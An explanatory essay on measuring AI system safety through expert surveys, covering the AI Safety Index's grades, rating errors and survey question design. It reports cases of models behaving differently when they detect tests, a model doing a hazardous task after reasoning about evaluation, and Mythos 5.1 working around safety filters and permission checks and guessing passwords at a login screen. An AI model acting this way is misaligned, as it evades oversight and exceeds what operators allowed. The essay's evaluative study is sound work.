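# Expert Surveys as a Measure of AI System Safety

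## What expert ratings of AI safety measure and when they are needed

An expert perception survey asks people with special knowledge of a subject to rate something they cannot measure directly. Political scientists have long used such surveys to compare countries on democracy and corruption, and in recent years a few organisations have begun to grade AI companies by related methods. The demand comes from people who have to make decisions without a direct measure of safety. For example, a hospital choosing between two AI assistants for its nurses wants to know which is safer, meaning which will less often cause harm, especially severe harm, on its own wards. A regulator with enough staff to inspect only one of two systems has much the same question.

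### Why safety is hard to observe

The failures that matter most are rare. If the hospital holds 10,000 trial conversations with one assistant and finds no dangerous advice, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300 at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, the nurses would get about 30 dangerous answers a year if they held 100,000 conversations. Comparing two systems takes even more trials. The hospital would need close to half a million conversations with each to have a good chance of telling a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

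Published tests are often much smaller than that. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) ran ten evaluations per model and found a gap of 34 points between the highest and lowest mean scores, but no model differed significantly from the others after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper attributes this to its small sample and predicts that a larger one would reveal real differences. That may well be right, but a buyer who relied on this ranking would have been choosing partly on noise.

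Aviation and nuclear power dealt with rare failures by learning from each accident. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI companies can rely on the same method, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

Much of the existing evidence is held inside the companies. An outsider who reads a company's published safety policy cannot tell whether its staff do more or less than the policy promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as a company that did less. It released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although its policy had committed it to sharing such results. They conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot judge how careful a company is from how much it publishes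 or how well it writes.

Tests also cover few of the conditions in which people will use a system. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) and found that 81% look only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Two of the 210 searched for kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. The review also shows that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use, because dangerous situations arise more often in some uses than in others.

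A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these results don't show whether they notice tests unprompted. On that question, *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

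An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like situations, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with a simple construction. Two models are each scored half the time in test-like situations and half the time in ordinary ones. One behaves safely in every test-like situation and unsafely in every ordinary one, while the other behaves safely half the time in each. Both score 50%, and no number of further runs will distinguish them unless the evaluator scores the two kinds of situation separately. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented figures, a model deceives its operators in 5% of test runs, below the permitted 10%. If being tested lowers the deception rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

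It is less clear how closely real models resemble the first of those two. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. However, the two groups of episodes may differ in other ways (a hazard that looks staged may also be easier to spot), and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of these mentions on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to an evaluation, then carried out the hazardous task anyway. An intervention by Anthropic, described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the awareness itself. When they altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that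 it voiced suspicion of a test less often, it became more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it.

### Latent traits and the errors in a rating

Safety is therefore a latent trait, which people infer from its signs because they cannot observe it directly. Ground truth is the correct value, which people could check a rating against if they knew it. Anyone with a good ruler can find the ground truth for the length of a table, but nobody knows it for the safety of the hospital's assistant when the decision is made, and for the rarest failures people may never know it.

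V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project, works with over 4,000 country experts and faces the same difficulty. Anyone can find out whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but it takes someone who knows the country to say whether it does so in practice. Similarly, anyone can check whether an AI company has published a rule for halting a dangerous release, but whether its managers would apply the rule in the week of a competitor's launch is a matter of judgement.

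The reliability of an expert rating is how little the score would change if other raters, or the same raters again, did the rating. Its validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Ten experts who have all read the same flattering profile of a company will probably agree, so their score will be reliable, but it may measure little beyond the profile. Vishwarupe and colleagues divide validity for AI tests into three parts, which also apply to expert ratings. Construct validity is whether the procedure captures the intended property, which it does not if experts asked about safety respond to how much they like the company. Ecological validity is whether the setting in which experts judge the system matches the one in which it will be used. An expert may know a system only from a chat window, for example, while the hospital will connect it to patient records. Inference validity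 concerns which conclusions the score supports.

A simple model shows where the errors come from:

rating = true level + rater's severity + error shared by all raters + individual error

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower than other raters do. It is a negative term in the sum, while leniency, its opposite, is a positive one. Severity doesn't change the ranking if every rater scores every system, because it lowers all the averages by the same amount. But when different people rate different systems, it can lower some averages more than others, so a system can come last because its raters were strict.

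Individual error is specific to one person's judgement of one system, such as an error caused by misreading a document or having an unusually bad experience with the product. These errors make some ratings too high and others too low, so averaging removes most of them. Averaging does not reduce shared error, which is common to all raters of a given system. They may all rely on the same press coverage, or all lack the same unpublished test result.

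Suppose that experts rate a system on a 100-point scale and that, leaving severity aside, their individual errors are typically 10 points and the error they share is 5. The typical error of their average is then √(5² + 10²/n), where n is the number of raters. This is about 11 points for one rater, 6.3 for seven, 5.4 for 25 and 5.1 for 100, so quadrupling the panel from 25 to 100 reduces the error by only 0.3 points. The raters' disagreement reflects only their individual errors, so an analyst who calculated the uncertainty from the spread of those 100 answers would report an error of 1 point when the actual error is about 5.

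Some errors are shared by a group of raters but not all of them. V-Dem warns that judgements may vary systematically across groups of experts, and the one large survey in which AI researchers rated named companies contains a clear case of this, discussed below.

### Four kinds of rating

People speak of "safety ratings" for at least four different things, which differ in what the rater has to go on.

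Measuring behaviour relies least on opinion. Evaluators give a system tasks and count what it does, as in the *SayDo* robot episodes. Someone must still choose the tasks and define an unsafe action, but the count then does not depend on what anyone thinks of the developer.

Raters who score against fixed criteria work from documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The raters published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact point of disagreement. The method measures written commitments, so a company could earn full marks for having a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high.

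Evidence-based panel grading leaves more to the experts' judgment. The organiser collects evidence on each company, and each panel member decides how to weigh it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts gave nine companies letter grades across 37 indicators.

In free perception surveys, experts receive no file to review and answer from what they already know. One example is Axios' *Expert survey* from October 2023, which polled 216 computer science professors at leading American universities. Of these, 56% called the heads of AI companies somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. The question was about the executives as a group, so the answers cannot be used to rank companies, let alone systems.

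The choice between these methods can change the result. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates the same companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind also scored higher than Meta in an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The 16-point difference between Meta's two scores matters more than the one-point gap between the companies in the first scoring, even if the scales are not strictly comparable. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower subject, because Meta's policy contains firmer commitments on paper, while the other ratings also count evidence such as published safety research. A hospital that consults any of these scores has to know whether it rates only the company's written policy or a wider range of evidence.

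### What surveys of AI experts have asked

Surveys of AI experts are now common, and most ask them to rate risks, policies or areas of research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 participants judged how severe the harm from each listed risk would be over five years under two scenarios. They did this by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. In GovAI's *New Survey*, 51 experts rated their agreement with 50 proposals about what developers of the most advanced AI should do. Other surveys ask for forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the largest of these, by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. None of these answers helps the hospital choose between two products.

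No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of experts to rate named AI systems for safety. Nobody knows how closely such experts would agree, how many would admit they cannot judge, or whether their ratings would predict later incidents. Evidence on those points has to come from other fields, mainly the measurement of democracy and corruption, and it may not apply to products that change every few months.

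The closest thing to an expert rating of AI system safety is a survey about companies. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI received a mean of 1.50, DeepMind 1.37 and Facebook 0.58. With about 100 ratings per company and standard errors of 0.06 to 0.09, the results were precise enough to distinguish Facebook from the other two, but not OpenAI from DeepMind. Trust in an organisation is also quite different from the safety of a system, and the survey took place three years before ChatGPT was released.

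The survey is more useful for what it reveals about shared error. Researchers with a first degree from China gave the Chinese company Tencent a mean of 1.59, while those with a first degree from the United States gave it 0.54. Some of that gap is leniency, because the first group gave higher marks to all ten companies. But the difference averages about 0.4 points for the seven Western companies and about 0.8 for the three Chinese ones, and leniency alone cannot explain the larger gap for Chinese companies. Each group gave only 9 to 32 ratings per company, but Zhang and colleagues also found in a formal test that the groups differ in how strongly they prefer Western companies to Chinese ones. A sample drawn only from the first group would have placed Tencent level with DeepMind, whereas the second group put it far behind. The China-educated researchers may have known more about Tencent or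 felt more loyal to it, or the others may have been prejudiced against it. Without ground truth, we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, and recruiting more people from either group would not help.

### When a rating is worth having

Expert ratings of an AI system's safety are worth collecting only if the experts know something that the available measurements don't show. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often an assistant reveals a patient's name when a stranger asks for it. The hospital should make that request a few thousand times and count how often the assistant gives the name, because a survey would only collect experts' guesses at that number.

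One way to apply the condition is to imagine two companies with the same test results, published policies and incident records. If the experts would rate the two companies the same, the survey adds nothing to the public record. If they would rate them differently, they either know something that isn't in the record or share a prejudice, and the ratings alone do not show which. A survey that agrees with published benchmarks is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the agreement may mean only that the experts have read the benchmarks.

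Experts could plausibly know things that the published evidence leaves out. Someone who has spent months trying to break several companies' systems knows which defences failed quickly, and may have seen failures that were never published. Former employees know whether managers followed the safety policy when a deadline approached. An expert without private facts can also contribute by knowing, for example, which of many tests resembles conditions on a hospital ward and how much weight its result deserves. The best argument for giving a panel a file of evidence is that its members can use this kind of knowledge to weigh the facts in it.

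Some experts have much more of this knowledge than others. A machine-learning professor with no contact with a company's safety staff may have little to go on beyond the news, and surveying a thousand such professors would add little, because they read the same news. The people who know most are often the company's own staff and the testers it pays, but they may be bound by confidentiality or have a financial stake in the answer.

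## The AI Safety Index: how a panel of experts grades AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, addresses the shortage of well-informed outsiders by giving the AI Safety Index panel a new file of evidence twice a year. The index grades companies rather than systems, so a hospital that looks up the maker of its AI assistant will learn how the company tests its models, what it has promised and how it treats staff who raise concerns, but not how often the assistant gives dangerous advice.

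### From evidence to grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies, mainly by their April 2026 position on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. France's Mistral joined the index for the first time, and China's DeepSeek stayed in although it had no model in the top ten when the institute chose.

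The institute's staff then gathered evidence under 37 headings, which it calls indicators. An indicator is not a score. It is a set of facts about each company on one topic, and the 37 topics fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use
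- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published policy for managing severe risks
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary commitments it has signed and how it deals with lawmakers

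The evidence covers the period up to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from the companies' own publications, and the rest from benchmark results, journalism and other organisations' assessments. In April the institute also emailed all the companies 35 questions on matters they rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies, the independence of outside testers and how their own staff use new models.

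The grading sheets give panellists much more information about some companies than others. On tests for biological and chemical weapons risk, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of evaluation, the number of experts who took part in one of them (nine in biology and two in chemistry) and the company's conclusions, while DeepSeek's entry is "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise relevant laws and codes from Europe, several US states and China, which the institute intends as background rather than as a marking scheme.

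Seven panellists received the sheets on 3 June. They were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; the machine-learning researchers David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj; the governance scholar Robert Trager of Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each panellist graded only the domains in their own field and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The sheets gave absolute standards for grading, so that a company's grade would not depend on how well the others did.

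Because panellists set their own weights, they can make the same judgements and still give different grades. Suppose two panellists agree that a company deserves a B (3.0) for identifying risks and a D (1.0) for governing them. If one weights identification and governance equally, the company gets a C (2.0). If the other puts three-quarters of the weight on governance, it gets a D+ (1.5). In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, one panellist put most weight on risk treatment and governance in the Safety Frameworks domain, because a good understanding of risk means little if nobody has the power to act on it. A reader who sees only the final grade cannot tell whether panellists disagreed about the facts or about their importance.

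The institute converts each letter grade to a number (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, down to 0 for an F). It averages the panellists' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally. An indicator in a domain with few indicators can therefore matter more than one in a domain with many. If panellists weighted indicators equally within domains, each of the four on existential safety would carry about 4% of the overall score and each of the ten on information sharing under 2%.

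### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
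| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The panellists gave some of the reasons for these grades in their comments. In Risk Assessment, they complained that no company had run a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment measuring how much a model helps people cause harm) on the models under review, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent check of its safety tests. In Safety Frameworks, they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic still has the best grade in that domain because panellists found its framework the most detailed.

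The Current Harms grade covers very different kinds of evidence. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than panellists had expected, which helped it get a C-. xAI failed after reports that people had used its model Grok to produce sexual images of minors, and panellists also marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides. For the hospital, the lawsuits and benchmark results are probably more relevant than anything in the Existential Safety column, but a panellist has to combine them with watermarking and military contracts in a single grade.

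### Why the letters do not average to the score

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The letters average less because the Future of Life Institute rounds each score down to the nearest letter value. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66, for example, becomes a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

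The letters therefore understate the numbers behind them. Anthropic's domain scores could average anything from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes 2.66. The other eight companies' scores also fit the rule. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report also printed the numerical domain scores, so it allows a direct check. Anthropic's six numbers in that report average 2.64, exactly its published score, while its letters average 2.57.

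Rounding down hides the most information at the bottom of the scale, where every score below 0.7 becomes an F. Mistral's letter grades average only 0.12, but its score is 0.33, so at least one panellist must have graded it above an F in a domain where its final grade is an F. The text of the institute's Summer 2026 report mistakenly gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, while the table correctly gives it a C under the boundary rule.

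### What changed between editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Panellists | Companies that answered the questionnaire | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | – | 7 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 | 2.64 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 | 2.66 |

The Future of Life Institute's overview of past editions gives only the numbers of companies, panellists and domains for the 2024 edition. In every edition since, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in the same order, and the top score has moved by no more than 0.03. Four panellists (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) have served on every panel. The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time.

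Some changes in grade reflect almost no change in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the cutoff for a C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, which the institute lists among its main findings. Its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have placed fourth even with its old score because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below 1.10.

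The lower scores are less stable, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. It scored 0.37 in Summer 2025, 1.02 in Winter 2025 and 0.47 in Summer 2026. The panel judged the same model, R1, in both 2025 editions. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in either edition, but its Safety Frameworks score rose from 0 to 0.55.

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 report suggests several possible causes for the rise in DeepSeek's score. Li and Zeng had joined the panel, and the institute had added a guide to Chinese regulation to the grading sheets after admitting in the previous edition that its method was "rather Western-centric". The institute had also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, but DeepSeek had signed none of the commitments, so these indicators are unlikely to have raised its score. Some of the improvement may have been real, as the institute credits DeepSeek's employees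 with speaking more openly about severe risks. But Li and Zeng were still on the panel, and the guide was still in the grading sheets, in 2026, when the score fell back by more than half.

Z.ai's grade for Risk Assessment fell from 1.50 to an F (below 0.7) between the last two editions. The domain's six indicators did not change, so they cannot explain the drop. In winter, panellists praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside testers publish their results uncensored, but in summer they found little of substance to assess. Between the two editions, Z.ai released a new model, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel, and Trager joined it. The drop could be due to the new model, the change in panellists, or stricter expectations among those who stayed.

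OpenAI's grade for Current Harms fell from 3.0 to 1.77 between the two 2025 editions, which alone took 0.2 points off the company's overall score. Several changes may have contributed. The institute had replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, because nobody could repeat the old tests on the newest models. OpenAI's flagship model had changed from o3 to GPT-5, two panellists were new, and the panel was now urging OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. The published scores cannot be used to separate the effects of these changes, but the institute could learn something about them by asking each new panel to regrade a few of the previous edition's sheets.

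### Confidential grades

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely panellists agree and have no direct measure of the index's reliability. The Summer 2026 report gives no error margins for its scores, and it prints only letters for the domains where both 2025 reports printed numbers.

Only a few people may be behind a grade. In the Future of Life Institute's earlier Winter 2025 edition, the scores for Current Harms were 2.43, 1.77, 2.10, 0.57, 1.00, 1.33, 1.67 and 1.43. Each could be the average of three letter grades, and the institute required at least three graders per domain at the time, so three of the eight panellists appear to have graded that domain. With three graders, one person who marks a company down by a full letter lowers its domain score by 0.33 and its overall score by almost 0.06, which is nearly twice the drop that took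 OpenAI below a C+.

Confidentiality also makes it hard to compare domains. The institute calls Existential Safety the weakest domain across the industry, but different people graded different domains, so the low grades there could partly reflect stricter panellists. The institute responds that its grading scales set the same absolute standards for everyone. The panel's comments also give substantive reasons for low grades, such as the finding that even the three best companies had no explicit safety strategy. Still, readers can't tell from the scales whether panellists applied them in the same way.

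Panellists may well grade more frankly when companies cannot see who gave which mark. The institute could keep their marks anonymous and still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades in each domain. Its summaries of the panellists' comments are currently the only evidence of disagreement. On Governance, for example, some panellists found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

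### The questionnaire and the grading of silence

One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is whether a company answers the institute's questionnaire. In Summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered took the top five places. The companies that answered also took the top places in Winter 2025, when xAI answered and Meta did not.

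The direct reward for answering is too small to explain this. If a panellist weighted the ten indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on this indicator would change the overall score by about 0.07 points. The indirect effect may be larger, because the answers are also evidence for other indicators. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, as do three of the four Governance indicators. Meta's Governance grade rose from D to D+ when it started answering, and xAI's fell from D to F when it stopped.

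Anthropic did not answer the questionnaire in Summer 2025 and still came first, with a score of 2.64. It answered in the next edition and scored 2.67, while its Governance grade fell from A- to B-. A company that already publishes a great deal may have little to gain from answering, and one with nothing good to report has a reason not to answer. The match between answering and ranking well may therefore mostly reflect which companies choose to answer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, draws a similar conclusion about motives. He told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that companies had shown little or no interest in the questionnaire at first, and that the higher participation "shows that they care".

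A related objection is that the index may treat a lack of disclosure as bad practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies control what they disclose. It says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out others, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral each received an F in Governance, although the panellists' comments on them were mostly about missing evidence.

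Giving low marks to companies that disclose little makes sense if the index measures accountability, since a buyer has good reason to distrust a company that will not say how it tests its products. The practice is harder to defend if the index measures safety, because a company may have done careful work that it has shown only to a regulator. Chinese companies, for instance, must submit to security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities, and the public may never see the results. The guide to Chinese regulation should help panellists allow for this, but it describes only what the law requires, not how a particular company performed.

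The institute also cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company can therefore get a better grade for a well-written document that its managers ignore. Journalism sometimes reveals the gap between policy and practice. For example, panellists thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

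### The publisher's interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and in October 2025 it issued the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The index's indicators include endorsement of that statement and a company's record on AI safety legislation. In Summer 2025, panellists lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against such laws. The institute says the index should put "reputational pressure" on companies.

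Several panellists are also publicly worried about AI, as Axios pointed out, naming Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. On the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell accuses them of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

The institute says that it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that its staff applied the same search procedures and standards of evidence to every company. The panellists volunteered, and they alone award the grades. The institute also accepts that their backgrounds inevitably influence their judgements. But its own staff choose the indicators, the evidence and the panel, so the panel is independent only in its grading. People without conflicts of interest can also still hold strong views. But much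 of the expertise on severe AI risks belongs to people who study those risks because they are worried, and a panel that excluded these people would know less.

If these interests made the whole panel too severe, that would undermine the claim that no company deserves more than a C+ but leave the ranking unchanged. If they led panellists to favour companies that talk seriously about existential risk, the ranking could change as well. The published figures allow a partial test of this second possibility. Whatever the exact numbers behind the letter grades, leaving out the Existential Safety domain could not change the order of the nine companies, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. The same is true of leaving out Information Sharing, the domain that contains the questionnaire, the Superintelligence Statement and the record on legislation. Z.ai's chief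 executive was the only company head to sign the statement, but his company still got a D in that domain, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. The test cannot rule out that panellists' general opinion of a company affects their grades in every domain.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to a report carried by NDTV. It publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. It also told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source work. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the controls they need. Mistral argues that outside scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe.

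Part of this objection is sound. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. For this reason, the panel for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition criticised Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) for releasing model weights, though it also gave them credit because users who run a model themselves keep their data private. A hospital might value that privacy highly and add its own filters and monitoring, but the index has no way to grade safeguards that a customer adds.

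Openness cannot explain most of Mistral's result, however. The company signed a commitment at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not published one. It scored poorly on safety benchmarks, and the panel found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. A developer of open models can write a framework, protect whistleblowers and publish test results as easily as any other company. Z.ai, which also releases open models, scored 0.88, compared with Mistral's 0.33. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire, which would have let the company describe safety work missing from the public record.

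### Grading against fixed criteria

Many of these difficulties come from the freedom the index gives its panellists. The 65 written criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to assess safety frameworks leave raters much less freedom. Another team can apply them to the same documents and see where the results differ. If a company's score changes after it revises its policy, readers can trace the change to particular criteria. With the index, readers can only guess why DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by half.

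Fixed criteria still involve judgement, because someone has to choose them and decide what deserves a score of 50%. They also cover fewer companies and less evidence. According to the institute, four of the nine companies it grades (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no published framework, so there would be nothing to score. The index's panellists can also count a lawsuit, a retaliation complaint or a failed benchmark against a company with a well-written framework, which Stelling and colleagues could not do.

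The two methods agree more closely when they assess the same thing. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally. In the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind scored well above Meta overall, 1.76 to 1.06, but both companies scored 1.5 in the Safety Frameworks domain. This supports Stelling and colleagues' explanation that the results differ because their study had a narrower subject. However, the panel worked from a detailed analysis of the frameworks by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such documents. The institute attributed any differences between the panel's scores and SaferAI's to the weights that the panellists chose.

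## Deciding what is rated and writing the questions

### One model under two names

Experts can disagree about the safety of an AI product because they are judging different things. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable has extra filters that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity.

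The filters make a large difference to what a hacker could do. In a test that supplied known crashes in the browser Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. When Fable's filters flag such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead on most interfaces. The filters fired so consistently in the cyber tests that Anthropic considers Fable no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8 and gives no separate cyber test scores for Fable. An expert asked to rate the misuse risk of "Anthropic's new model" could therefore defend a very high rating or a much lower one, depending on whether they had Mythos without safeguards or Fable in mind.

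Filters also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the previous pair of models in June, says that under 5% of sessions on average triggered Fable 5's safeguards and acknowledges that the safeguards caught some harmless requests. A nurse who uses such a product therefore deals with two models and a set of filters, and a rating of either model alone would not cover her experience.

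What experts should be asked to rate depends on the decision the survey will inform. A regulator worried about theft of a model's weights should ask about the model without safeguards, because a thief could run it without its filters. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first should ask about companies, as the AI Safety Index does. A hospital needs a rating of the deployed system, including the safeguards and the hospital's own settings. Those settings matter. Mythos 5.1, for example, handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions tell it how to behave safely.

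Besides naming the product, the question needs to give a date, because a developer can adjust the filters without changing the name. It also needs to specify how the product is used and by whom. Yu and colleagues found tenfold differences in risk between uses, and a hurried nurse will cause different failures from a thief looking for patient records.

### From "safety" to questions that experts can answer

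The question "How safe is System X?" leaves each expert to decide what safety includes. One may think of biological weapons and another of wrong drug doses, and the organiser won't know which each expert had in mind. V-Dem avoids this by asking about specific concepts, such as academic freedom, because experts are better at rating those than "democracy" as a whole. For an AI system, a specific question might be "How often would System X act outside its authorised task?"

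Even that question is ambiguous until the organiser states the conditions. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs showed the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled. But in a test where a login screen blocked the task and nobody had supplied a password, the model tried to guess one every time. The two figures cover somewhat different actions, but experts who had read only the first would answer very differently from those who had read only the second.

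The unit matters too, because a long task can involve a hundred separate outputs. If every incident happened in a different task of that length, incidents in 0.01% of outputs would affect 1% of tasks.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, warn that very concrete questions about a broad concept often make the answers more reliable without making them more valid. Experts might agree closely about how often an assistant oversteps its task without telling the hospital anything about the assistant's medical advice. The hospital would need separate questions about dangerous advice, leaks of patient data, unhelpful refusals and how quickly the developer fixes a reported fault, and could put each one to people who know that subject.

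### One complete question

The hospital could put the question about unauthorised actions like this:

> **Question:** How often would System X act outside its authorised task?
>
> **Conditions:** Rate the version on sale to hospitals on 1 October 2026, with its standard safeguards. It can read patient records and draft messages. The nurses on one ward give it about 100 tasks a day and do not try to misuse it.
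>
> **Definition:** The system acts outside its task when it opens, changes, sends or deletes something without permission from the nurse's request or the hospital's rules. Count such actions even if they did no harm or helped to finish the task. Do not count bad advice or refusals.
>
> **Answers:**
>
> - 0, routinely: at least once a day
> - 1, often: less than once a day, but at least once every ten days
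> - 2, occasionally: less than once every ten days, but at least once every three months
> - 3, rarely: less than once every three months, but at least once every three years
> - 4, almost never: less than once every three years

The questions use time intervals because adverbs alone are too vague. V-Dem describes each level of its scales in a full sentence and still finds that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "weakly". Intervals also let the hospital compare the answers with its own logs later.

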